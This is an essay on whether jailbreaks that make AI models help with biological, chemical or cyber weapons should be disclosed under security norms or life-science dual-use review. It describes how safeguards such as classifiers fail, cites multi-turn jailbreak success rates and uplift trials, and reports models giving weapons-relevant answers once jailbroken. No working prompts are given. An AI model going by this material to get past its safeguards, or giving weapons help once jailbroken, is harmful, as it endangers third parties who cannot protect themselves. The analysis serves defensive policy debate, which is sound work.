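# Disclosing AI Jailbreaks That Unlock Weapons Assistance: Security Disclosure or Dual-Use Research Rules

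## Jailbreaks, weapons assistance and two ways of handling a dangerous finding

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Often the help is of little consequence, but some jailbreaks make a model assist with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Those weapons could injure people who, for the most part, neither use the model nor sell it. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak can follow the practice of either of two fields. Computer security researchers have long reported flaws privately, waited for a fix and then published. In the life sciences, rules require some research to be reviewed before it is done, and a few results may never be published in full. It is unsettled which approach suits a jailbreak that unlocks weapons help, and how much the stricter rules would burden the people who look for jailbreaks.

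### The safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and some of what it learns would help a person who wants to do harm. Developers use several safeguards against this. In refusal training, people rate the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model until it refuses dangerous requests. In adversarial training, developers collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by independent experts, notes that adversarial training is limited because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Somebody therefore has to find the jailbreak, and the developer has to hear about it, before this training can begin.

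A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to guard its model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier is triggered, the system sends the request to a less capable model. It is hard to decide what to block. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A request from such a laboratory can look much like one from someone planning an attack, and sophisticated attackers know how to exploit the resemblance. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology query. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which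 cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests, though professional work in fields such as virology still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company has since set up an access program for biology.

Unlike a classifier, which evaluates one exchange, account monitoring tracks users over time. Bengio and colleagues describe providers that use AI systems to detect accounts linked to known malicious actors and block them before they can send a harmful prompt. They add that such enforcement can hinder safety research. It can do so because a researcher who probes a model for jailbreaks sends much the same traffic as an attacker. Some companies and governments therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute researchers who test in good faith within stated rules.

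Developers combine these layers because none is reliable alone, but even the combination can fail. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. Success rates were as high as 88%, and no model resisted fully. These rates measure only how often the models answered, so they don't show how much the answers would help anyone. Still, developers do not dispute that their defenses can fail, and Anthropic wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defenses.

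Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the developer blocks out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because making a weapon takes many steps, and a user can keep asking questions and describe what went wrong, rather than being refused after one answer as with a narrow jailbreak.

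Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which the company gave outside testers ten forbidden queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* quotes the researchers as worrying about universal jailbreaks because they "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards." But a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to nine of the queries would not have counted, even though the company would very much want to know about it. The industry also doesn't agree on how to grade severity. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor.

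### Uplift, information hazards and open weights

Whether a jailbreak matters for weapons depends largely on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model's help than with other available tools. For example, a model gives a beginner some uplift if it finds out why their bacterial cultures keep dying after web searches have failed, but none if a textbook explains the mistake just as well, however expert the model's answer sounds. Catastrophic uplift is uplift towards an attack that could kill or severely harm very many people.

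To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. A February 2026 paper on novices and biology tasks, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, uses the same baseline, defining uplift as performing "better than with internet-only resources." Researchers can't legally or ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so they usually set harmless tasks that require similar skills. The results are mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models without safeguards helped substantially with such tasks, and earlier ones that found small effects or none. When the research groups SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. These results become outdated quickly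 as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift," meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. That definition is strict, since help can also count as uplift when it saves a person months of work they could have done without it.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and classified its types in *Information Hazards* (2011). *Types of information hazards* repeats the standard example from his typology, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. His typology also includes the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. Jailbreak findings can be hazardous in either way. A transcript may contain dangerous instructions, and news that a certain model will answer such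 questions may lead people to try. The definition covers only true information, and a jailbroken model may confidently give a wrong protocol that is useless to an attacker. The person who found the jailbreak may be unable to tell whether the protocol is correct.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, anyone can download. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The developer can't patch or withdraw copies that people already have. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, as Bengio and colleagues explain, so a determined attacker may not need a jailbreak. This complicates disclosure. In security practice, a finder is expected to keep quiet until a fix is out, but copies that people have already downloaded may never get one.

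### Coordinated disclosure, full disclosure and dual-use review

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, and its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into stages. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* describes a recent case in which Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI security, found jailbreaks in two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, 2026, and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot then opened an internal review.

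Next, an analyst at the vendor confirms that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is relative to the others in the queue. The vendor then prepares a fix, which is ideally a patch for ordinary software but more likely a retrained classifier for a jailbreak. A classifier can be more or less effective. After the June report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained one that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

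Meanwhile, the finder may set a deadline, or agree on one with the vendor, after which the finding can be published whether or not the fix is ready. Without a deadline, a vendor could delay acting on the report indefinitely. Vendors tend to see this differently. BSA, a trade association of software companies, says that the terms of vendors' reward programs typically require researchers to wait until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy before publishing.

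The last step is publication. CERT/CC defines coordinated disclosure as including telling the public that the flaw exists and what to do about it. Publication is therefore planned from the start, and the waiting period is meant to make publication safer.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw in working detail without waiting for a fix. Supporters argue that publicity forces a slow vendor to act and lets users protect themselves in the meantime, if necessary by switching the product off. The drawback is that attackers can read the details at the same time. The two camps disagree mostly about timing. Both start from a flaw that somebody has already found, and both expect the details to become public.

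Review in the life sciences starts earlier. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. Reviewers at the scientist's institution or funding agency assess such work before it begins and again while it is under way. They ask whether anyone should produce the result at all, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and what precautions the work needs. They also ask how the scientists should communicate their findings, which can mean publishing in full, leaving out certain details or withholding the result. These practices grew out of long disputes over pathogen research and are still changing. In a *Nature* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that DURC policies account for the risks that AI brings.

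### One finder and three possible answers

Suppose an independent security researcher with no ties to any AI company has spent some weeks testing a widely used closed model. She has found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons help, a single technique that gets detailed answers to every question on her test list. A quick trial suggests that it also works on a rival company's model. She is not a biologist. She has saved on her computer the technique, the transcripts and some notes on why she thinks it works.

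She has to decide whom to tell. The developer of the first model is the obvious choice, and the rival probably needs to know too, but each message gives the technique to more people and creates another copy that might leak. She cannot judge whether the model's answers are correct, and asking a biologist to check them would mean sharing them. She might also go to a government body, if she knows of one that accepts such reports from strangers.

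She also has to decide what to write for each audience. To reproduce the failure, the developer in practice needs the technique and some evidence that it works. Other researchers would learn most from her notes on the cause. Readers of a public post may need to know only that the safeguards failed and how badly. But if she hopes to publish a paper, peer reviewers will want proof, and the transcripts are the best proof she has.

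Timing the disclosure is no easier. If the new classifier stops 99 attempts in a hundred, she has to decide whether that counts as a fix. If the technique turns out to work on an open-weight model, she could wait indefinitely for a fix. She has also already collected the transcripts to show that the jailbreak was universal. A dual-use reviewer would have asked beforehand whether she needed real weapons questions for that, or whether harmless questions that trigger the same classifier would have been enough.

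One answer is that she should follow security practice by reporting to both companies, setting a deadline, and publishing the technique once they have fixed it or the deadline has passed. This is quick and familiar, and it gives developers the examples they need for training. It also assumes that publishing the details will ultimately do more good than harm. That assumption is reasonable when readers can install a patch, but it seems weaker when the harm would fall on a third-party victim (someone harmed through a model they neither use nor supply), who has nothing to install.

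Under life-science practice, she would instead have sought a review before testing, and the reviewers might have let her go ahead on condition that she never publish some of the results. But she has no institution to review her work, and someone who wants to use the same jailbreak will not apply for permission. If the rules mainly slow down people like her, developers will hear of fewer jailbreaks, and some of the unreported ones will remain available to attackers.

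The remaining option is to combine the two approaches. The finder would report the jailbreak privately as quickly as in security, but publish with something closer to the caution used in biology. The usual method is tiered access, which releases different parts of a result to different readers according to need and verified identity. The companies would get the working technique at once, vetted researchers might get the finder's account of why it works, and the public would learn that the safeguards had failed and how seriously. A finder working alone cannot decide who counts as vetted or which jailbreaks are dangerous enough to need tiered access, so someone else has to.

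## Who is harmed, and whether the case for disclosure survives

Security researchers have argued for decades that publishing flaws makes people safer. They mostly had software in mind, where a flaw endangers the people who run the program. A jailbreak that unlocks weapons help mainly endangers people who have no connection to the model, and parts of the argument are much weaker for them.

### The security case for publication

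The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), called public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security." His argument and others like it draw on some or all of these premises:

- Users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.
- Publicity forces the vendor to fix it.
- Attackers probably know about it already, so publishing tells them little.
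- A fix exists and reaches the people who need it.
- Other people learn from the flaw and build better defenses.

Schneier later applied the same reasoning to biology in *Securing Medical Research* (2012), which discusses a dispute over whether journals should publish two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The potential victims were the general public. He thought secrecy would fail there too, but he conceded that a flaw in every copy of Windows "is not as bad as a vulnerability that affects every individual person."

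### Whether the victims can protect themselves

When someone publishes a flaw in web server software, the people who run servers can install a patch, block suspicious traffic or switch the server off. Their ability to respond seems to matter a good deal. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that finders had first reported privately. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner but also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that firms put countermeasures in place faster, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws.

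Someone exposed to an engineered pathogen doesn't run the model, so they have nothing to patch or switch off. Publication would still let attackers start earlier, but the victims could do almost nothing to stop the attacks sooner, which would be up to the vendor.

A supporter of publication can reply that others may act on the public's behalf. A health agency that knew a popular model was giving out weapons advice could watch more closely for unusual infections, and companies that use the model could switch to another. These measures depend on knowing that the safeguards failed and how badly, and the exact wording of the jailbreak would not help the health agency further. Self-protection is therefore a reason to warn the public but a poor reason to publish the technique. It is a somewhat stronger reason with cyber weapons, since a hospital that fears an attack can at least patch its own computers.

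Even in software, some users can't protect themselves. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled a planner setting, on the public's behalf, how long a vendor has before a flaw becomes public. If some users have a work-around, the planner has more leverage over the vendor and sets a shorter deadline. But work-arounds can raise the total cost to society, because users who have them impose costs on those who don't. Nearly everyone lacks a work-around for a biological jailbreak, so the same reasoning would favor a longer deadline.

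### What the vendor stands to lose

Schneier makes an economic case for pressuring software companies. He argues that a flaw is largely an externality to the company, meaning that it mostly harms other people. The company therefore treats it as a public relations problem, and publicity makes that problem worse until the company fixes the flaw. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors called the flaws "theoretical." Companies started patching promptly only when researchers published the full details. In his view, private reporting works today only because vendors know that full disclosure may follow.

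Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. But Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, saw no good data showing that embarrassment leads vendors to produce more secure software, and some anecdotes suggesting that it doesn't. Both could be right, since publicity might speed up a particular patch without making the next product more secure.

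An AI company has even less to lose from harm to third parties. A software user harmed by a flaw is usually a customer, who can complain or buy from someone else. The victim of an epidemic may never have heard of the model, and investigators may never connect the attack to it. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which could be far less than the damage from a catastrophe. AI companies have other reasons to fix jailbreaks, including their reputations, the threat of regulation and the consciences of their staff. But a company that considered only its own losses would spend much less on safeguards than the public would want.

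The fact that a company bears little of the loss can support either publishing the technique or keeping it secret. Such a company needs more outside pressure to act, which seems to favor publication. But publication creates that pressure by leaving people exposed until the company acts. In software, those people are mostly the company's customers, who get better products in return for the risk. Third-party victims get much less in return and have not been asked to accept the risk, which is a reason to keep the technique secret.

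The two conclusions conflict only if publishing the technique is the only way to put pressure on the company. A finder could instead announce that the model has a serious flaw and say how long the company has known, or go to a regulator or a large customer. Schneier's history is the strongest objection to this, because vendors dismissed that kind of announcement. An independent evaluator could help by reproducing the jailbreak and publicly confirming that it works. The company could then hardly call the flaw theoretical, and attackers would learn little about the technique.

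Some pressure does seem necessary. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that the researchers reported to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20. They say they received no meaningful feedback and could find no other way to report it. OpenAI replied within days and passed the findings to the teams responsible. This is one side's account of a single case, but the treatment it describes resembles the neglect that led software researchers to start publishing.

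### Whether attackers already know

If attackers already have a technique, publishing it does little extra damage. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated how often independent parties find the same software flaw. Across more than 2,600 flaws, the rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. This was higher than the 1% to 9% in earlier work, but still too low to show that attackers probably already know about a given flaw. The true rate may be higher, since an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet is unlikely to appear in the data.

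AI tools have since made rediscovery more common. In *Significant raise of reports*, a contributor to the Linux kernel security list who posts as wtarreau (2026) wrote that the list now received 5 to 10 reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Every day, the list received duplicate reports of the same bug from different people, which he said had "never happened before." Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who blames people "finding the same things with the same tools."

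Rediscovery can also end a period of secrecy early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a flaw called Dirty Frag, which Hyunwoo Kim had reported to the Linux security team on the understanding that it would stay secret until May 12, 2026. On May 7 an unrelated developer accidentally revealed it, and Kim published before all the patches were ready. In the oss-security mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with an AI model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

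The same may well happen with jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can look for them, and automated tools can try many variations. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that secrecy works poorly when attackers can easily test a defense many times and learn from each attempt. AI companies can make this harder by banning suspicious accounts, but banned users may open new ones.

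Reports of the same jailbreak from two researchers are evidence that it is easy to find, but they don't show that someone who wants to cause mass harm has found it, which is what matters. Many hobbyists look for jailbreaks, while presumably very few people want to build a biological weapon. A universal jailbreak that gets past several layers of safeguards may also take weeks to find.

Attackers may also have older techniques that still work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreak methods on eight open-weight models. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and questions about indiscriminate weapons were among those with the largest increases. A new jailbreak therefore adds little for an attacker who is content with one of the weaker models, but it adds more if it works on a stronger model that resists the old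 methods. Some of the larger models in the test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

If attackers are likely to find a technique soon, telling the vendor and fixing the problem become more urgent, but publishing the technique may still not be the right response. Linux developers have a particular reason to give up on secrecy, because they write their fixes in public, where attackers can read them. A company that retrains a private classifier reveals much less.

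### Whether a fix exists, and who has to hear about it

Rescorla notes that many machines remain vulnerable months after a software flaw becomes public because their owners haven't installed the patch. Publishing the flaw helps by alerting them that they need to install it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can update the classifier once and protect every later conversation. In this respect a jailbreak is easier to deal with than a software flaw, but one of the main reasons to tell the public about it no longer applies, since users have no patch to install.

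Swire's analysis leads to the same conclusion. He found that disclosure helps most when there are many users to protect, no way to warn them without also warning attackers, and no authority that can put the defense in place. Secrecy works better for an army, which knows who its own people are and can order them to change their defenses. The developer of a hosted model is closer to the army's position, because the developer needs to know the technique but its users don't have to do anything.

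But the developer may not be the only defender. The same technique might work on several companies' models, and many smaller firms run their own copies of open-weight models. A finder can email the leading AI companies but can't track down every firm that has downloaded a model. Publication would reach more of these firms, but it would also reach attackers, who can keep using old copies after careful firms have updated theirs.

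Fixes for jailbreaks are also often partial. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* describes findings of its kind as "inherently complex to fix." A classifier may stop nearly all attempts that resemble the original, yet miss a variation that an attacker works out after reading about the technique. Publishing a software flaw after a good patch does fairly little harm, because the patch closes the flaw for everyone who installs it, but the details of a jailbreak may remain useful to attackers after the fix.

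### What other defenders can learn

Of the arguments for disclosure, shared learning holds up best when the people at risk are the public rather than the system's users. If researchers study a jailbreak and build a better classifier, it protects people who have never heard of the model, without their having to do anything. Schneier credits the progress of cryptography to researchers who published their attacks, because in his view nobody can learn to build secure systems without learning to break them. He also worries that students and professors would avoid a field in which they couldn't publish. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case for publishing an attack on one family of language models, arguing that withholding such findings would leave developers unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover for themselves.

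It is less clear how much detail this learning requires. Schneier thinks leaving out technical details offers little protection, because other researchers can often reconstruct them once they know a result is possible. If so, a vague announcement would be more dangerous than it looks. Still, some attackers don't have the time and skill to reconstruct the details.

Some jailbreak researchers withhold details. *ADVERSA* (2026) named the general strategies that had worked against commercial models but left out the exact prompts, on the grounds that they would help attackers without a comparable benefit for research. Other researchers could request them. Maple and colleagues also withheld their prompts and code, but let authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. The field can still learn a good deal from such papers, but ordinary readers can't check the results, and people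 outside the trusted group who might have thought of a better defense lack the details they would need.

### Software, locks, viruses and nuclear weapons

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked more generally whether AI researchers should follow the norms of computer security. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe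 objected that AI researchers relied too heavily on comparisons with a single field.

One proposal is to weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone," capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste widens this zone considerably, although the attacker may still lack the laboratory skills to act on the answers.

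The benefit to defenders depends on similar factors. Defenders may already know about the problem, or be unable to use what they read. The benefit also depends on how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one is possible, and how easily it would spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If everyone who found a weapons jailbreak published it because others were about to, attackers would have a steady supply of jailbreaks.

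On these criteria, software flaws are an unusually good case for disclosure. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and it spreads automatically over the internet. The flaws are also fairly easy to rediscover. The authors contrast this with several other kinds of knowledge:

- **Viruses.** Some are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make them may help attackers without giving defenders much to work with.
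- **Locks.** In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Research on uranium enrichment would help a country build a bomb, but the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason given is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to patch than software, although some defense should be possible in many cases. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognizing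 each other by voice.

That reason applies only partly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak looks more like a software flaw than a weapon design, because the company that runs the product can usually do something about it. Developers can also train a classifier on the technique, whereas a centrifuge design has no such defensive use. But the consequences of a jailbreak resemble those in the virus case, because if an attacker gets useful help and builds a weapon, the public may have no good defense against it. The comparison therefore supports giving the technique to developers more clearly than it supports giving it to everyone.

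The framework also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that openness has other benefits, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, which might outweigh a loss of security, so a researcher could accept their analysis and still publish.

Later writers have not settled the matter. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks* largely repeats the security argument that Shevlane and Dafoe criticized. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, come closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's position. They observe that coordinated disclosure is hardly possible for an AI agent that can break into many different systems, because there is no single vendor to notify. They suggest that review boards assess the most dangerous security research before publication, as in the life sciences. But they point out that setting up a biology laboratory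 is expensive, while using or copying an AI tool costs very little. Rules that rely on laboratories being few and easy to find may not work as well for AI.

### An illustrative calculation

Rescorla put the basic trade-off into an inequality. Suppose that a researcher is the first person to find a software flaw. If she reports it and the vendor publishes it with a fix, attackers will exploit machines whose owners are slow to install the fix, at a cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability p_r. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public cost follows when the flaw comes to light. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

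p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Rescorla deliberately tilted his analysis in favor of disclosure by assuming that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. He still could not show that finding and publishing flaws reduced the total damage from intrusions.

A variation on this can take account of who the victims are. Let p be the chance that attackers hold the technique, T the number of months it works, and d the share of the harm that victims can avert once told. The subscript 1 means that the finder publishes and 0 that she doesn't. Publishing lowers expected harm if

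p1 × T1 × (1 − d) < p0 × T0

Suppose an unpublished jailbreak works for 12 months, and there is a 20% chance that attackers have it. If the finder publishes it, attackers certainly have it, but publication forces the company to fix it within three months. These numbers are invented, and the results are useful only for comparing the options.

| What the finder does | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
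| Keeps quiet | 0.2 × 12 | 2.4 |
| Publishes, and victims can avert 60% of the harm | 1 × 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Publishes, and victims can avert none of it | 1 × 3 × 1 | 3.0 |
| Reports privately, and the company fixes it in two months | 0.2 × 2 | 0.4 |

For the same jailbreak, publishing halves the expected harm if victims can protect themselves and raises it by a quarter if they can't. With these numbers, publishing is better than silence only if victims can avert more than 20% of the harm.

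The answer also depends on p0, the probability that attackers find the technique themselves. If AI tools raised p0 from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected harm from silence would be 6.0, and publishing would be better than silence even if victims could not avert any harm. A private report would still be the best choice, with an expected harm of only 1.0.

Private reporting loses its advantage if the company is slow enough. With p0 back at 0.2, publishing is better for victims who can avert 60% of the harm only if the company would take more than six months to fix the jailbreak after a private report. For victims who can avert none of the harm, the threshold is 15 months, five times as long as the fix would take after publication.

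The software evidence gives a rough idea of whether such delays are likely. Arora and colleagues found that vendors were 137% more likely to patch after disclosure. If the chance of a fix stays the same from month to month, a vendor that needs three months after publication would need about seven without it. The harm from a private report would then be about 1.4. Publishing would cause slightly less harm (1.2) if victims can avert 60% of it, but much more (3.0) if they can avert none. AI companies may be faster or slower than software vendors were twenty years ago, so these figures are not a forecast.

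The calculation omits several things, which don't all bias it in the same direction. It accounts for whether attackers have the technique but not how many do, so it probably understates the danger of publishing. It also leaves out harm that continues after the company fixes the jailbreak, since an attacker can keep the answers and old copies of an open-weight model may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

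On the other side, the calculation doesn't count what other researchers learn from publication, which might prevent many later jailbreaks. It leaves out the possibility that researchers who can't publish will stop looking. A private report may also leak, or never reach another company whose model has the same weakness.

Finally, the finder could publish only part of what she knows. She might announce only that the safeguards failed and that the company has had her report for two months. Some attackers would then start looking for the flaw, so p would rise above 0.2. But it would probably stay well below 1, and the company would still have a reason to hurry.

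## When a jailbreak gives catastrophic uplift

How carefully a finder needs to handle a weapons jailbreak depends on what an attacker could do with it. A jailbreak gives catastrophic uplift if the model's answer makes possible a mass-casualty attack that would otherwise have been out of reach. News reports often merge this claim with two weaker ones, that somebody got past the safeguard and that the model's answer was accurate.

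A transcript is enough to show that a model answered a forbidden question, but someone with the relevant training has to check whether the answer is right. Even if it is, researchers can show uplift only by testing whether people do better with the model than without it.

### Getting past the safeguards

Cisco's July 2026 tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are evidence of a bypass. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, calls the answers "potentially dangerous." The article names the products but not the versions, so the models' age is unclear.

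The 88% success rate that Constantin's headline attaches to these biological weapons queries appears to come from a different Cisco test, which covered harms in general. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 7.89% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions.

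The success rate is an imperfect measure even of bypass. Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the content filters that companies may add to finished products, and they deliberately included prompts that tended to succeed. They warn readers not to treat the rate as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate." The success rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single prompt and 24.68% of the time over several turns. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. A finder who reports that a jailbreak "works" therefore needs to specify the model version and settings.

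These models were recent when Cisco published the report in May 2026, but companies replace models quickly. By July, OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-5.6 family.

### Whether the answers are right

The Journal's investigation also found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed some of the conversations and judged some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with only high school biology to follow, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

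That is more worrying than a bypass rate, because qualified people checked the content. But the reviewers only read the text and did not watch anyone try to follow the instructions. Experts can easily underestimate how hard a procedure is for a beginner, and they may not notice missing steps because they would fill them in without thinking.

A jailbreak may itself make the model's answers worse, an effect researchers began calling the jailbreak tax in 2025. The input that gets past a safeguard may obscure the question or push the model into an unusual way of answering, so that it complies but makes more mistakes. A jailbreak that only gets past a separate safety classifier may reduce quality much less, because it need not disturb the model's reasoning.

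The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, is hard to measure on real weapons questions because somebody would have to grade dangerous answers. A safer method is to train a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems, and then jailbreak it. If the original model solved 90 of 100 problems and the jailbroken one solves 60, the tax is a third of the original model's correct answers.

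Small losses in accuracy can matter a good deal in a long procedure. Suppose a person who can't spot mistakes relies on the model for each of ten steps. If the model is right 95% of the time, all ten steps will be right about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 80%, that chance falls to about 11%. The accuracy figures are invented, and the calculation assumes independent errors and no second tries. Someone who can test each step and ask again would do much better, and so would a trained biologist who notices when an answer looks wrong.

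Any figure for the jailbreak tax from 2025 is now out of date. A newer model may keep more of its ability under the same technique, or be capable enough that even a degraded answer is useful. A finder would have to measure the tax again for each model and each jailbreak before treating it as a reason to worry less.

### Trials on a computer

The best public evidence on uplift comes from two trials that compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from mid-2025 and now more than a year old.

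After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate," but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the models clearly improved accuracy, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

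On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did relative to them. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

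The one exception to the pattern was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, and suspect this removed most of the models' advantage, since nobody had to search for the method. If so, the models helped mainly by finding and assembling knowledge, and would help an attacker less if they already had the right document. But this result is weak evidence, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

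According to the trial's abstract, 89.6% of participants with access to the models "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. That figure would include people who never met a refusal and people who met one but didn't mention it. The result suggests that safeguards rarely hindered this sort of work, but it doesn't show that nine in ten novices could jailbreak a model to get help with a weapon.

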